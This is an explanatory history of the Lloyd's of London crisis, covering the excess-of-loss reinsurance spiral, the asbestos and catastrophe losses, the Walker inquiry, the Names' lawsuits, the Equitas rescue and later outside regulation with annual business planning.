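Reinsurers sell excess of loss cover in layers and normally charge less for the higher layers because fewer losses reach them. In the spiral, however, a loss that got past the lowest layers could go straight through to the top. Underwriters still charged less for the top layers, and some considered those layers almost free of risk.

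A rate of 2% was not unusual there, so £1 million of premium meant taking on £50 million of risk. At that rate a syndicate breaks even, before expenses, if it has to pay out in full once in fifty years. But the market's working assumption was that about five major catastrophes would reach it every 25 years. If each had exhausted a given layer, the break-even rate for that layer would have been nearer 20%. That figure is too crude to use as a price, because not every catastrophe would have exhausted every layer, but it gives some idea of how much too low 2% could be.

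Bain thinks that underwriters who fully understood the spiral could also profit from the cheap cover at the top. At hypothetical rates, an underwriter could accept £10 million of risk in a low layer for 5%, pass it on through a higher layer for 2%, and keep £300,000 while bearing almost none of the risk. These trades added to the volume of claims that later went round the spiral.

Recruitment helped to push prices down. More Names gave underwriters more capacity to use, and ordinary insurance was not very profitable, so they moved into excess of loss business instead. Between 1983 and 1988 Lloyd's total premiums rose by 61% and its excess of loss premiums by 201%. Of the 80 syndicates started between 1982 and 1988, 52 wrote excess of loss business. Many of the newcomers were marine underwriters who were used to frequent small losses and had little experience of rare, enormous ones.

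The people arranging the business earned more as its volume grew. Brokers took a 10% commission each time a risk changed hands. Managing agents got extra premium income that was cheap to administer and, at first, brought in a lot of cash. Members' agents were paid according to how much capacity they placed on syndicates, and spiral syndicates could take a lot of it.

Lloyd's mainly monitored syndicates by their premium income. If an underwriter charged 4% for a layer, a premium of £1 million meant £25 million of exposure. When competition cut the rate to 2%, the same premium meant £50 million, so syndicates could double their exposure without going over the limit Lloyd's checked. The Council had ample legal power by then to ask for exposure figures, so this failure had little to do with the weaknesses that the 1982 Act had fixed.

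### Who lost the money

Piper Alpha came between severe European storms in October 1987 and January 1990. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and Hurricane Hugo, the San Francisco earthquake and an explosion at a Texas chemical complex followed that autumn. This was partly bad luck. Bain cites an actuary's calculation that the chance of a year worse than 1989 was 1 in 125.

But Lloyd's also bore an unusually large part of these losses. Bain gives estimates of Lloyd's share as 55% for Piper Alpha and between 31% and 36% for Hugo and the two storms, whereas an independent estimate of its likely share of a major American storm in 1984 was about 15%. The comparison is loose, particularly for Piper Alpha, an oil platform, because Lloyd's specialised in marine and energy risks. But it fits Bain's argument that cheap cover in London attracted catastrophe risk from the rest of the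 world.

The table uses Bell's figures for the market's annual results. Each year's result came out about three years later.

| Year of account | Result (£ million) | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 509 profit | 1990 |
| 1988 | 549 loss | 1991 |
| 1989 | 1,863 loss | 1992 |
| 1990 | 2,319 loss | 1993 |
| 1991 | 2,047 loss | 1994 |
| 1992 | 1,193 loss | 1995 |

The five losses total just under £8 billion. Some figures were different when first announced. In June 1993, for example, the chairman put the 1990 loss at £2.9 billion, an average of £100,000 for each Name according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Huge Losses Force Lloyd's To Look for New Funding*.

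Because of this delay, new Names committed themselves to loss-making years before they learned of the losses. A Name who joined in January 1989 had seen only profits. The Court of Appeal noted that when Lloyd's showed new Names its last seven results, the figures were between four and ten years old. Lloyd's announced its first overall loss for 21 years in June 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lloyd's of London Reports $831.8 Million in Red Ink*. By then the new Name had already committed herself to 1989, 1990 and 1991, the three worst years.

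The losses also fell unevenly. Duguid told Gregson and Lau that about 10,000 of the 34,000 Names had big problems and that 5,000 of those faced losses of more than £600,000 each. If he is right, about 15% of the Names faced losses of at least £3 billion between them. Much of this came from the spiral. Chatset estimated that certain syndicates lost about £3.5 billion on spiral business between 1989 and 1992, a little under half of the market's total loss for those four years.

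The best-known cases were the syndicates run by two agencies, Gooda Walker and Feltrim. The Independent reported that Gooda Walker's losses were eventually expected to reach £925 million. Names had rushed to join its syndicates because they seemed successful. Its chairman, Anthony Gooda, liked to assure recruits that they would neither make nor lose a fortune with him, according to The Independent. A review commissioned by Lloyd's found that Gooda Walker's syndicates routinely insured one another, and that some members' agents had placed Names on its syndicates and no others. Those Names may have thought they were spreading their risk across several syndicates when the same hurricane could hit all of them. The agency also recruited Names through a subsidiary, a conflict of interest that Neill had left to be handled by disclosure.

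Insurance companies had joined in the spiral as heavily as Lloyd's syndicates, and by one set of estimates they carried 45% of the Piper Alpha loss and more than 60% of the losses from Hugo and the two storms. Several got into serious trouble, but their shareholders could lose only what they had invested and did not have to sell their homes to cover the losses.

### The Walker inquiry

By early 1992 many Names believed that insiders had arranged all this for their own benefit. Lloyd's asked Sir David Walker, a former head of the Securities and Investments Board, to investigate allegations that working Names had got onto the good syndicates and left external Names with the bad ones, and that brokers and underwriters had run the spiral to earn fees. That June, a minister cited Walker's inquiry and several others as the government's reason for not holding a public one (Hansard).

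Walker's committee found that Lloyd's had no historical data on how individual syndicates had performed, and that its records did not show which syndicates wrote spiral business or which Names worked in the market. Lloyd's regulated itself and was accused of letting insiders put their own interests first, but it had apparently never kept the records needed to check that accusation. The committee had to write its own definitions and sort the data itself. It counted as LMX syndicates those that met a threshold for this kind of reinsurance (£1 million of premium was enough), and it found 87 of them in 1989.

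The committee found no fraud or conspiracy and thought ordinary commercial motives explained the spiral's growth. But it found that some managing and members' agents had worked to standards of care "materially below best practice". Underwriters had charged far too little, had often failed to add up how much they could lose in one disaster, and had saved too little in the good years of the mid-1980s. Some agents had cared more about their relations with brokers than about their duties to Names. The committee also believed brokers had heavily influenced the underwriters of several loss-making syndicates.

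Insiders had done better than external Names. According to Bell's summary, the difference was small, and Walker thought it understandable given how much more insiders knew. *Inquiry condemns laxity at Lloyd's* (Moore, 1992) gave a harsher account, in which professionals had received preferential treatment and Walker called this "unattractive". But some members' agents lost as much as the external Names they advised. Their losses fit better with a market where a minority of insiders chose well and many others understood as little as their clients than with a plot in which every insider knew what was coming.

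Walker was an independent member of the Council of Lloyd's, and two of his four colleagues ran reinsurance companies. Peter Hain, a Labour MP, attacked the report in a Commons motion, *Regulation of the Lloyd's Insurance Market* (Hain, 1992). He alleged that these two colleagues had claimed millions on the spiral, and that five Council members who managed syndicates had bought £623.5 million of reinsurance from the "dustbin" syndicates. According to Hain, one of Merrett's syndicates had lost £230.8 million and passed on all but £1 million of it.

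These figures show who collected from whom, but not that the buyers knew the sellers would be ruined. Any careful underwriter buys reinsurance, and a company that claimed on the spiral did not necessarily gain from it. Mercantile & General, where one of the two men was chief executive, is among the companies Bell lists as having suffered from the spiral's collapse. Hain's objection to the committee's membership is harder to answer. If Lloyd's wanted angry Names to believe a finding that nobody had cheated them, it would have done better to choose people with no stake in the market.

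The committee recommended higher standards for agents, better data and much closer supervision, with managing agents setting underwriting plans and checking that underwriters kept to them. It rejected the idea, still common in parts of the market, that underwriters needed almost complete freedom to do their jobs. This broke with the tradition of non-interference that Fisher had left alone in 1980. Walker did not think the changes needed new legislation.

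### The allegation that Lloyd's recruited to dilute its losses

Lloyd's membership grew from about 6,000 in 1970 to more than 32,000 by 1988, according to Pearson. Entry had become much easier. Bell writes that Lloyd's cut the wealth requirement from £75,000 to £50,000 and created a class of "mini-Names" who needed only £37,500. Applicants could meet the requirement with a bank guarantee secured on property. Membership also carried prestige and a tax advantage, because Names could set underwriting losses against their taxable income. In the 1970s, when the top rate of tax was 98%, a loss of £1,000 might cost a Name only £20 after tax relief.

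Some of the Names who later sued had another explanation for the growth, which they called "recruit to dilute". They alleged that people at the centre of Lloyd's had known since the 1970s that enormous asbestos losses were coming, and had recruited outsiders to share them. Existing members might have wanted this because it would reduce how much each of them had to pay. If £300 million of unexpected claims fell equally on 6,000 Names, each would pay £50,000, but with 30,000 Names each would pay £10,000.

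Some of the evidence from the early 1980s does look bad. In September 1980 a member of the committee wrote in an internal memo that one possible American ruling on asbestos could make it impossible ever to close the accounts with certainty. Early in 1981 a member of the market's asbestos working party said that syndicates would not be able to cope "when the floodgates open". The auditors' letter came a year later. Meanwhile Lloyd's was telling prospective Names in its brochures that its audits were rigorous, and had decided not to mention asbestos specifically in the briefing for their interviews.

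The timing is evidence against a plan dating from the 1970s. Lloyd's cut the property requirement in 1970 because it was short of capacity, and membership had tripled to about 19,000 by 1980, when asbestos claims were still few. The most damaging evidence of earlier knowledge was a witness's claim that a leading underwriter had said at a golf match in 1973 that asbestos would change the wealth of nations. The trial judge, Mr Justice Cresswell, did not find the witness reliable.

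The run-off contracts also count against the allegation, at least in its strongest form. Experienced people like Outhwaite, Merrett and Meacock would hardly have taken on other syndicates' asbestos claims as late as 1982 if the whole market had known what those claims would cost. The sellers may still have known more than the buyers. A working member of Lloyd's raised that suspicion in 1989, but the investigators Lloyd's appointed did not find it substantiated.

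Insurance Times reported that Cresswell rejected the dilution claim, partly on the ground that recruiting was the agents' business, not Lloyd's. That is a rather formal answer, because Lloyd's set the entry requirements and published the brochures. By the time of the appeal, the Names' lawyers had dropped the claim of a grand conspiracy, and they lost on the narrower charge of fraud because they could not prove dishonesty. New Names did dilute the old losses. On this evidence, it seems unlikely that this was a deliberate policy, though some people at Lloyd's clearly knew enough by 1982 to have warned newcomers.

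In his 2022 book on the crisis, Pearson accepts that fraud, catastrophes and weak governance all mattered, but doubts that they would have brought Lloyd's so close to collapse without what he calls "delusions of competence". He draws on psychological research suggesting that experts judge the limits of their expertise poorly, and that long success in a stable business makes them complacent. Experts also tend to follow one another, and Lloyd's encouraged this because a leading underwriter set the price and the others mostly decided whether to take a share at that price.

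If Pearson is right, insiders should have made mistakes that cost them money, and they did. Bain quotes evidence from one of the court cases that even some specialist underwriters did not know in 1987 that there was a spiral. Sir Peter Miller, chairman of Lloyd's in the mid-1980s, testified that he had not been aware that serious asbestos illness could appear twenty years or more after exposure. Cresswell found this surprising, but we would expect such gaps in knowledge under Pearson's explanation.

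His explanation works less well for the people who saw the danger. Even Outhwaite spoke about the risks of the spiral at a conference in April 1988. That November, another underwriter said the market sometimes seemed bent on destroying itself. A third, John Emney, proposed that reinsurers should estimate early how much of each disaster would come back to them, and warn the others. The market never adopted his proposal. Overconfidence was probably part of the reason, but so were financial incentives. Brokers and agents earned more while the business grew, and any underwriter who raised his prices alone would have lost business to the rest.

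No one was responsible for adding up the market's total asbestos losses, which was also a problem. Each underwriter estimated the losses for his own syndicate, and an auditor checked the estimate. The committee thought it was not its place to second-guess the underwriters and auditors. The Names argued that Lloyd's had deliberately avoided making its own estimate for the whole market. Cresswell disagreed, accepting evidence that the task would have been enormously complicated and foreign to the way Lloyd's worked. Lloyd's eventually had to make an estimate in the mid-1990s, when it could not rescue itself without one.

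## Lawsuits, new capital and the rescue, 1991 to 1996

### When Names stopped paying

The Central Fund could cover the occasional Name who failed to pay. But in the early 1990s agents sent demands to thousands of Names at once. Many could not pay, and others refused because they thought their agents had been careless or dishonest.

Suppose a syndicate of 1,000 Names with equal shares has to pay £50 million in claims, or £50,000 each. If 400 of them refuse, the syndicate is £20 million short, and nobody can make the other 600 pay more than their own £50,000. Lloyd's can use the deposits of the 400 and sue them for the rest, but the lawsuits could take years. To pay every valid claim on time, Lloyd's has to take the money from the Central Fund. Each new levy to refill the fund gives members of other syndicates another reason to resign.

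By March 1993 some 15,000 to 17,000 Names, about half the membership, were suing agents and underwriters, according to a letter that the Court of Appeal cites. In the Sasse affair, only 38 Names had caused trouble over the solvency certificates that Lloyd's needed to trade. *The Lloyd’s Reconstruction And Renewal* (Wilkinson and Hertz, 1998) reports that New York's insurance department decided the main trust fund protecting American policyholders held too little, and that in 1995 Lloyd's had to put $500 million into another one. Stephen Merrett, an underwriter who had taken on other syndicates' asbestos claims, writes in openDemocracy's *Lloyd’s of London insolvent again. Government in denial. Action required* that banks had also lent billions of pounds to members and firms at Lloyd's.

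### Suing the agents

Names had much more success against their agents than against Lloyd's. The House of Lords removed a large obstacle on 25 July 1994, when it ruled in *Henderson v Merrett* that a managing agent owed a duty of care even to Names with whom it had no contract. It decided the Feltrim and Gooda Walker appeals at the same time. The Independent summarised the principle as being that someone who takes responsibility for a service that another person relies on must perform it with care, unless their contract provides otherwise.

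Members' agents were also liable. By agreeing to underwrite on the Name's behalf, they had made an implied promise to take reasonable care, and they were still bound by it after handing the work to a managing agent. The ruling also helped Names who sued late. The time limit for a contract claim runs from the breach, but the limit for a negligence claim runs from the damage, which at Lloyd's could come years later. The agents had objected that this would let Names get around the time limits Parliament had set.

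*Deeny v Gooda Walker* was the first big test of whether the underwriting had been negligent. The Independent's *Law Report* (1994) records that 3,095 Names claimed £630 million for losses between 1988 and 1990. The agents replied that the Names had knowingly accepted unlimited liability in a risky business, and that nobody could have foreseen so many catastrophes in a row.

Mr Justice Phillips found for the Names on 4 October 1994. He accepted that an underwriter may expose Names to large losses if he has planned for them and told the Names. He held that the exposure at Gooda Walker was negligent because it was "unintended, unplanned and unjustified by any proper analysis of risk". A competent underwriter would have decided how much his syndicate could afford to lose, bought enough reinsurance to keep losses within that figure, and kept checking his position.

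The agents also argued that everybody knew spiral business was a gamble. Coyle (1994), in *A key round to the names*, reports that the judge rejected this because most of the defendants had not seen it that way. He also refused to excuse an underwriter for being no worse than his peers, since a whole profession can have lax standards. He thought the market would not have existed in that form if everyone in the spiral had been competent. His judgment went further than Walker's inquiry, which had criticised standards of care but could not award damages.

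The Names did not recover all their losses. They were entitled to damages that would put them where they would have been if their syndicates had bought enough reinsurance against five named catastrophes. A Name who had lost £200,000, of which £150,000 came from those five events and exceeded the syndicate's existing cover, could expect roughly £150,000. In January 1995, in a further round of *Deeny and Others v Gooda Walker Ltd and Others*, a judge held that the damages were taxable as trading income.

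Other Names sued over reinsurance to close. In 1985 a Merrett syndicate closed its 1982 account and passed the old claims to the following year's members. Mr Justice Cresswell later held that it should have left the account open. When the account was closed, Merrett chaired the Lloyd's committee responsible for members' solvency, so he was in charge of checking whether other syndicates had reserved enough while making the same mistake himself.

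Names who won in court were not certain to be paid. The Names' lawyers put the Gooda Walker damages at £504 million, about half of the £981 million that all the agents and their liability insurers eventually contributed to settle every case against them. Names who won early might have collected in full and left little for those still waiting for a trial, so a settlement covering everybody had some appeal even to Names with a strong case.

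### Suing Lloyd's

Lloyd's had more money than a failed agency, but section 14 of the 1982 Act protected it from damages for negligence. The courts also decided that it owed Names no duty to take care. In *Ashmore v Corporation of Lloyd's*, Names argued unsuccessfully that Lloyd's should have warned them about matters that seriously threatened their interests, and should have monitored the premium income of an agent in trouble. In *Society of Lloyd's v Clementson*, they argued that their membership contract contained an unwritten promise to regulate the market with reasonable care. That argument failed before Mr Justice Saville and again on appeal.

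The appeal judges reasoned that a Name entrusted his fortune to his agents and looked to them for protection. Lloyd's had powers over those agents, but it had never taken on responsibility for protecting Names from them. Lloyd's had advertised itself differently, though this may be a fair reading of the contract. In June 1985 its chairman, Peter Miller, told members that the Council had built a regulatory system in which they and prospective members could "fully place their trust". Membership applications for the next year were running 20% ahead of the year before, and Miller suggested that this was one of the right times to join.

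Lloyd's accepted that it had to act in good faith. Names who still wanted damages from it had to prove dishonesty, and the case in which they tried to do so did not end until 2002.

### New capital and two boards

Lloyd's began looking for a solution before the worst results came in. In November 1990 it asked David Rowland to lead a task force on how the market should be trading in five to seven years. The task force's report, published in January 1992, recommended admitting investors with limited liability alongside the Names. It also proposed a central stop-loss scheme, a kind of insurance that would cap the losses of each Name with unlimited liability.

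The task force called the old liabilities one of the gravest threats to the market. It tried to estimate what asbestos and pollution would cost Lloyd's as a whole, but gave up because the uncertainties were too great. It also rejected a central scheme to deal with the liabilities. The Court of Appeal thought it took "the trauma of further losses and further litigation" for Lloyd's to accept that it needed such a scheme.

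The Morse report of June 1992 dealt with governance. Until then the same committee had promoted the market's business and enforced its rules. Morse recommended replacing it with a Market Board for the first job and a Regulatory Board for the second, both reporting to the Council. Lloyd's accepted this. (The Court of Appeal dates the change to the start of 1995, but it also mentions a letter to the chairman of the Market Board in March 1993, so at least one board seems to have existed by then.)

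With Morse's two boards, the people enforcing the rules no longer had to look after sales as well. This was an improvement, because one committee had previously wanted more Names and also decided how much to tell them about asbestos. But the Regulatory Board still answered to the Council of Lloyd's, so no one outside the market was in charge of regulating it.

Rowland became chairman, and his April 1993 business plan included the proposal for new capital. Companies could join from January 1994, about 24 years after Cromer had recommended admitting them. By 1998 they supplied 60% of the market's capacity, according to Wilkinson and Hertz. Individual Names could also convert to limited liability, according to *LLM1020*, part of HMRC's tax manual on Lloyd's.

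Limited liability protected investors from ruin but did not reduce the losses. If a company had put up £5 million and its share of a disaster came to £8 million, it lost its £5 million and the Central Fund had to cover the other £3 million. A Name would have owed the full £8 million, and the fund would have paid only if his wealth ran out. So the other members now had more to lose from a badly run syndicate, and presumably more reason to want it supervised.

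### The settlement

Names rejected a first settlement offer early in 1994. That turned out to be sensible, since they won in the House of Lords and in the Gooda Walker case before the end of the year. A list attached to the trial judgment in the later fraud case has 13 judgments for 1994 and 25 for 1995.

In May 1995 Rowland published a new plan, Reconstruction and Renewal, and told members that without radical action he did not believe Lloyd's could survive "in anything like its present form". The plan would end the lawsuits and move all liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a separate company, Equitas. The first estimate of what Lloyd's would offer Names was £2 billion, but the formal offer, sent on 30 July 1996, was £3.2 billion. Names had probably gained a good deal by keeping up the pressure.

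About £1.1 billion of this came from the people Names had been suing. Agents and their insurers paid £981 million, and auditors paid £156 million, including £116 million from five accountancy firms. The market had to provide the rest. Merrett complains that solvent members paid far more than they legally owed, but the plan probably could not have worked otherwise, because those who owed the most could not pay.

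Names received their shares of the £3.2 billion as credits against the price of reinsurance with Equitas and any earlier losses they had not yet paid. Andrew Duguid, the former Lloyd's official, told Gregson and Lau that the final deal capped each individual's losses at £100,000. The Names with the largest losses gained the most, including some who had chosen their syndicates badly. A committee chaired by a deputy chairman of the Association of Lloyd's Members worked on how to share out the credits fairly. A second committee, which included representatives of Names who were suing, compared the plan with the alternatives and took its own legal advice.

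In return, Names gave up every claim connected with 1992 and earlier years, including claims against Lloyd's. They had until 28 August to decide, but Lloyd's later extended the deadline. Almost 95% of the more than 33,000 Names accepted, and 1,752 did not.

This is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it looks, because a Name who refused could go on suing but still owed the premium for Equitas, and Lloyd's took people to court for it. Insurance Law Monthly's *The status of Lloyd's* reports that the courts upheld this obligation in a series of cases and rejected every challenge to the plan. In 2007, Names resisting bankruptcy proceedings argued that Lloyd's had abused a public office, and the Court of Appeal ruled against them. Lloyd's kept negotiating with people who had refused, however, and HMRC notes that Lloyd's gave some of them further credits.

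### How Equitas worked

Equitas provided reinsurance to close on a very large scale. Names from hundreds of syndicates paid it to take over their remaining liabilities, including those from years that no later syndicate would accept. Lloyd's, firms in the market and the Names all contributed to the £14.7 billion premium. Equitas also received the right to collect on the reinsurance that the old syndicates had bought. It managed the claims and paid policyholders directly.

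Setting the price required the estimate that the task force had abandoned. The estimate took about three years, cost more than £100 million and was finished in May 1996. Asbestos, pollution and health claims made up about 40% of the liabilities, and some of those might take another 20 to 40 years to settle. Duguid says that actuaries had hardly worked on this kind of insurance in London before. The actuaries could apply one method to every syndicate, unlike the underwriters who had set the price of reinsurance to close each year. The Government Actuary had to approve the result.

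Under English law a Name who buys reinsurance still owes the policyholder, so the Names remained legally liable for their old policies and were protected only while Equitas could pay. If it ran short, it could pay a fixed proportion of each claim instead of going into ordinary insolvency. On a claim of £1 million, for example, it might pay £700,000. The policyholder would then have to pursue the original Names for the other £300,000, and some of them had signed policies in the 1960s and might by then be bankrupt or dead.

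Equitas had little margin for error. It started with a surplus of £588 million, or 4% of the premium. By March 1998 this had grown to £718 million, partly because of a new agreement with Lloyd's. An error much smaller than those underwriters had made about asbestos in the 1980s could still have wiped out the surplus.

The new investors were still partly exposed to the old losses. Wilkinson and Hertz point out that certain American trust funds protected both old and new policies. If Equitas had failed and claims had drained those funds, the new market would have had to refill them or risk losing much of its American business.

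### The fraud case

Of the Names who refused the settlement, 216 fought on in *Society of Lloyd's v Jaffray*, nearly all of them in response to a demand from Lloyd's for the Equitas premium. They claimed that Lloyd's had tricked them into joining. The trial in 2000 lasted 64 days and used three Names as test cases: Sir William Jaffray, who had joined in 1982, and two others who had joined in 1979 and 1988.

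To prove deceit, the Names had to show that Lloyd's had told them something it knew was untrue, or did not care whether it was true, and that they had relied on it and lost money. Lloyd's had decided not to raise asbestos specifically at the interviews for new members, and the appeal judges found the Names' complaint about the lack of any warning "compelling", but the complaint could not win them the case because silence alone was not deceit.

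The Names relied instead on the brochures that Lloyd's gave to applicants. According to the 1981 brochure, each member's accounts went through a "rigorous audit". Mr Justice Cresswell held that the brochures did not contain the promises the Names alleged. In July 2002 the Court of Appeal disagreed with him in part, holding that an ordinary applicant would have understood that a rigorous system existed for making reasonable estimates of future claims, including claims not yet reported. Lloyd's removed the word "rigorous" from the brochures in 1986, but they still gave the same impression.

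The court also held that this was untrue throughout the period from 1978 to 1988. The work on Equitas had shown that many syndicates had far too little in reserve, so the audits cannot have produced reasonable estimates.

The Names still lost because they could not prove that anybody at the centre of Lloyd's knew it was untrue, though they had quite a lot of evidence. At the end of 1979 auditors reported 40 cases in which a syndicate's reinsurance to close had looked too small after a year. Two years later there were 63. In December 1983 the government's trade department wrote that the minimum reserves for long-tail American business looked "very weak indeed". Lloyd's agreed the following April that they looked weak, but said that investment income from the reserves would help. In July 1985 Sir Peter Green, the former chairman, wrote in a letter that Lloyd's was having to recover past overpayments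 of profit "from a far larger number of current names".

The judges weighed this against what people at Lloyd's had done. The March 1982 letter to agents told them to assess their asbestos claims properly and accepted that some accounts might have to stay open. Its author kept money in the market. Another committee member, Mr Nelson, increased his underwriting from £202,500 in 1979 to £312,500 from 1982, and shared the losses of two of the worst-affected syndicates. Some of the auditors who had written that asbestos liabilities were impossible to determine kept signing accounts without qualification.

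The judges were not convinced by Lloyd's explanation of the auditors' letter, and they had "great anxiety" about new Names joining syndicates with these liabilities. But they found that the evidence fell well short of proving dishonesty. A parliamentary committee had reached a similar view in 1995. It criticised Lloyd's for not giving full information to people who joined from the mid-1980s, but rejected the theory of a dishonest recruitment policy.

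According to Insurance Times, a spokesman for Lloyd's said the judges had "thrown out all allegations of fraud". This was accurate, but the same judges found that Lloyd's had for years given new investors untrue descriptions of its audits. Lloyd's was not liable for deceit if it sincerely believed what it said, and earlier cases had decided that it did not have to be careful. Together, these rulings meant that a Name could not claim damages from a self-regulator that honestly overrated its own system.

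### Did the rescue work?

Duguid thinks it did. Lloyd's went on trading, most of the lawsuits ended, and companies invested in a market he describes as clean. The first companies had arrived more than two years before Equitas opened, so Equitas was not a condition for admitting them, but it must have made later investors easier to find. The government authorised Equitas but, unlike in the banking crisis of 2008, put in no public money. By 1998 the rating agencies Standard & Poor's and A.M. Best rated Lloyd's A+ and A respectively.

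Merrett's main objection is that the plan aimed to keep Lloyd's trading and never established who was guilty. He is hardly neutral, since he lost a case in 1995 to members of his own syndicates, and the courts established fault both in that case and at Gooda Walker. But his objection is fair for agents whose cases had not come to trial, because the settlement paid their Names something and ended any chance of a judgment against the agents.

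Policyholders may also have lost money. The lawyer Richard Astor, in *Lloyds of London The Curious Case of Equitas Re*, argues that Equitas used warnings about its own possible insolvency to persuade American companies to settle for less than Lloyd's owed them. He quotes a 1999 talk by its claims director, who gave the example of paying $36.84 immediately instead of $100 in ten years. Ignoring the legal costs that an early settlement would save, the policyholder would need to earn about 10.5% a year on the $36.84 to have $100 by then. Large companies with lawyers agreed to these settlements with the reinsurer voluntarily, so the settlements do not show that Equitas cheated anyone, but they make it harder to say that the rescue cost policyholders nothing.

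Astor also predicted that Equitas would become insolvent, which would have sent the claims back to Lloyd's and the Names. Instead, in October 2006 Equitas reached an agreement in principle with National Indemnity, part of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. National Indemnity would reinsure all of Equitas's liabilities, provide up to $7 billion of further cover and take over its staff. Names also got a small part of their premium back. The deal made Names much safer, although they were still legally liable if Equitas and the reinsurance failed to cover the claims.

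In 2009 Equitas began transferring the old policies to a company, which would then owe the claims in place of the Names. Duguid says the transfer freed the Names from their liabilities. Merrett maintains that a drafting error in the Treasury's legislation left the Names with most of those liabilities.

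## A statutory regulator and central minimum standards, 1995 to 2026

Lloyd's came under a public regulator in 2001, but it did not require syndicates to get their business plans approved until the start of 2003. Politicians wanted the regulator because the losses of 1988 to 1992 had destroyed trust in self-regulation. Lloyd's later tightened its own control of underwriting because it had again lost a great deal of money.

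### How Lloyd's got an outside regulator

In May 1995, the same week David Rowland published his rescue plan, the House of Commons Treasury and Civil Service Committee condemned self-regulation at Lloyd's as inadequate. Eisenhammer (1995) reported in *Lloyd's needs outsider, MPs say* that the committee wanted an outside body under the Treasury, with a majority of public-interest members. The committee also blamed Names for taking no interest in the market's affairs until they started losing money. It criticised Sir Alan Hardcastle, Lloyd's head of regulation, for seeming keener to bury the past than to examine evidence of negligence and fraud. One member, Mike O'Brien, complained that Hardcastle kept deferring to Rowland when MPs questioned him. Lloyd's had recently given regulation and promotion separate boards, but O'Brien clearly did not think this had made the regulator independent of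 Rowland, the chairman.

Lloyd's put up little resistance. Its chief executive said on television, "We're not defending self-regulation at Lloyd's, not at all", according to The Independent's *Middleton backs outside regulation*. When the Commons debated the committee's work that December, the Labour MP Giles Radice called Lloyd's "a massive self-regulation failure" (Hansard, 1995). The committee's Conservative chairman, Sir Thomas Arnold, said that as far as he knew the market had never refused to pay a policyholder, but he still thought the existing arrangements could not fully restore confidence.

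No legislation followed before the 1997 election. That May a panel set up by Lloyd's and chaired by Hardcastle himself recommended outside supervision. According to Business Insurance's *Benefits of External Regulation Spelled Out in Report* (1997), the panel worried that several of the market's senior regulators were also executives of firms in it. It noted that other financial markets had more outside supervision, and hoped the change would reassure both customers and Names. It also wanted a specialist unit to assess how far risks could accumulate across the whole of Lloyd's, which nobody had done for asbestos or the LMX spiral.

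The new Labour government was already planning a single regulator for most of the financial industry, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), and in January 1998 it announced that the FSA would also supervise Lloyd's. Under the plan set out in HM Treasury's *Stronger Powers for the Financial Services Authority* (1998), managing agents and members' agents would need the FSA's authorisation. The FSA could also intervene in the market and would have a reserve power to supervise members directly. The Independent reported that Lloyd's and the Association of Lloyd's Members quickly welcomed the plan. By then Lloyd's seems to have regarded an outside regulator as good for business.

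The Council of Lloyd's kept a major role. Ministers did not expect to amend the Lloyd's Acts (Hansard, 1998), so members still could not sue Lloyd's for negligence. The government's priority was policyholders. That July the minister Patricia Hewitt told the Commons that better supervision should reduce the risks to members, but that people who chose to trade in insurance had to accept its risks. The government intended to protect members from underwriting losses only as far as policyholders' security required (Hansard). Capital providers would get properly regulated advice on which syndicates to join, but they would bear the loss if the advice was sound and the underwriting still turned out badly.

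The new regime took effect on 30 November 2001, according to the legal text *Regulation of the Lloyd's Market under FSMA*, six and a half years after the committee had called for it. Lloyd's could still fine and ban people for misconduct, as Insurance Times noted, but like FINRA it now had a public regulator above it. In 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two regulators, both of which oversee Lloyd's today. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises insurers' ability to pay claims, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers.

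### Losses under the new investors

While Parliament was working on the law, Lloyd's had four more very bad years. In *Testing times for the franchise* (about 2004), the insurance writer Robert Miller calls the losses on the 1998 to 2001 accounts phenomenal. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the last of those years much worse. Business had been losing money since 1997, but syndicates hardly cut back. The market's capacity was £10 billion in 1996, £9.9 billion in 1999 and £10.1 billion in 2000.

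By then companies with limited liability supplied most of the capital. If professional investors were enough to restrain underwriters, capacity should have fallen as prices became inadequate. The market also had a separate Regulatory Board, and Equitas had taken over the old asbestos claims. None of these changes gave anyone the job of telling a syndicate that its plans were likely to lose money.

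In 2002 a strategy group under the chairman, Sax Riley, proposed to create that job. Lloyd's would act as a franchisor, with managing agents as its franchisees. They would share its name, licences and Central Fund, and in return would have to meet its requirements for underwriting and managing risk. Riley assured members that this would not mean "second guessing day-to-day underwriting decisions", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lloyd's Market Reforms Draw Wide Support* (2002). His promise shows that the tradition of non-interference was still strong.

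Members approved the reforms in September 2002, and an eleven-member Franchise Board replaced the Market Board and the Regulatory Board the following January (Insurance Journal (2002)). Lloyd's had recombined the two jobs it separated on Morse's advice less than ten years earlier. This was less dangerous than it would have been in the 1980s because the FSA now oversaw the market from outside.

The same package stopped new Names from joining with unlimited liability from the start of 2003 and replaced three-year accounts with annual ones from 2005. By 2007 large companies supplied 85% of the market's capital and individual members only 7%, according to HMRC's *Introduction to Lloyd's*.

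### One managing agent's year

Lloyd's' *2004 Annual Franchisee Business Plans* (2003), a bulletin to the market, gives the timetable for the second round of plans. Suppose that an agent runs a syndicate with outside investors and wants to accept £100 million of premiums in 2004, £70 million for property and £30 million for ships' hulls. (The dates below are real and the syndicate's figures are invented.)

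The agent was due to send Lloyd's a forecast for each class of business by 20 June 2003. Lloyd's would then pass the forecast to the members' agents and companies whose money backed the syndicate, and individual members could ask for it. In the 1980s a Name could wait three years to learn how a syndicate had done, so seeing its forecast six months before the year began was a considerable change.

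The agent updates the forecast by 1 August and delivers the full plan by 12 September. If it wants to buy reinsurance from a related company, which is how money disappeared at PCW, it must ask for consent in the plan.

In September or October, Lloyd's staff visit the agent to discuss the plan. The agent expects to pay £33 million in claims and expenses on its £30 million of hull premiums. Lloyd's will not approve that, and after some argument the agent agrees to keep only the best £10 million of the hull business, which reduces the syndicate's total to £80 million.

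The plan also helps determine how much capital investors must provide, because Lloyd's feeds it into a model that weights each class by risk. If the model required 60p for every £1 of property premium and 40p for every £1 of hull premium, investors would have to provide £46 million for the approved plan. A real model also allows for the chance that several classes will have a bad year together. Under the present rules, which follow the European Solvency II regime, the basic requirement is enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should occur only once in 200 years.

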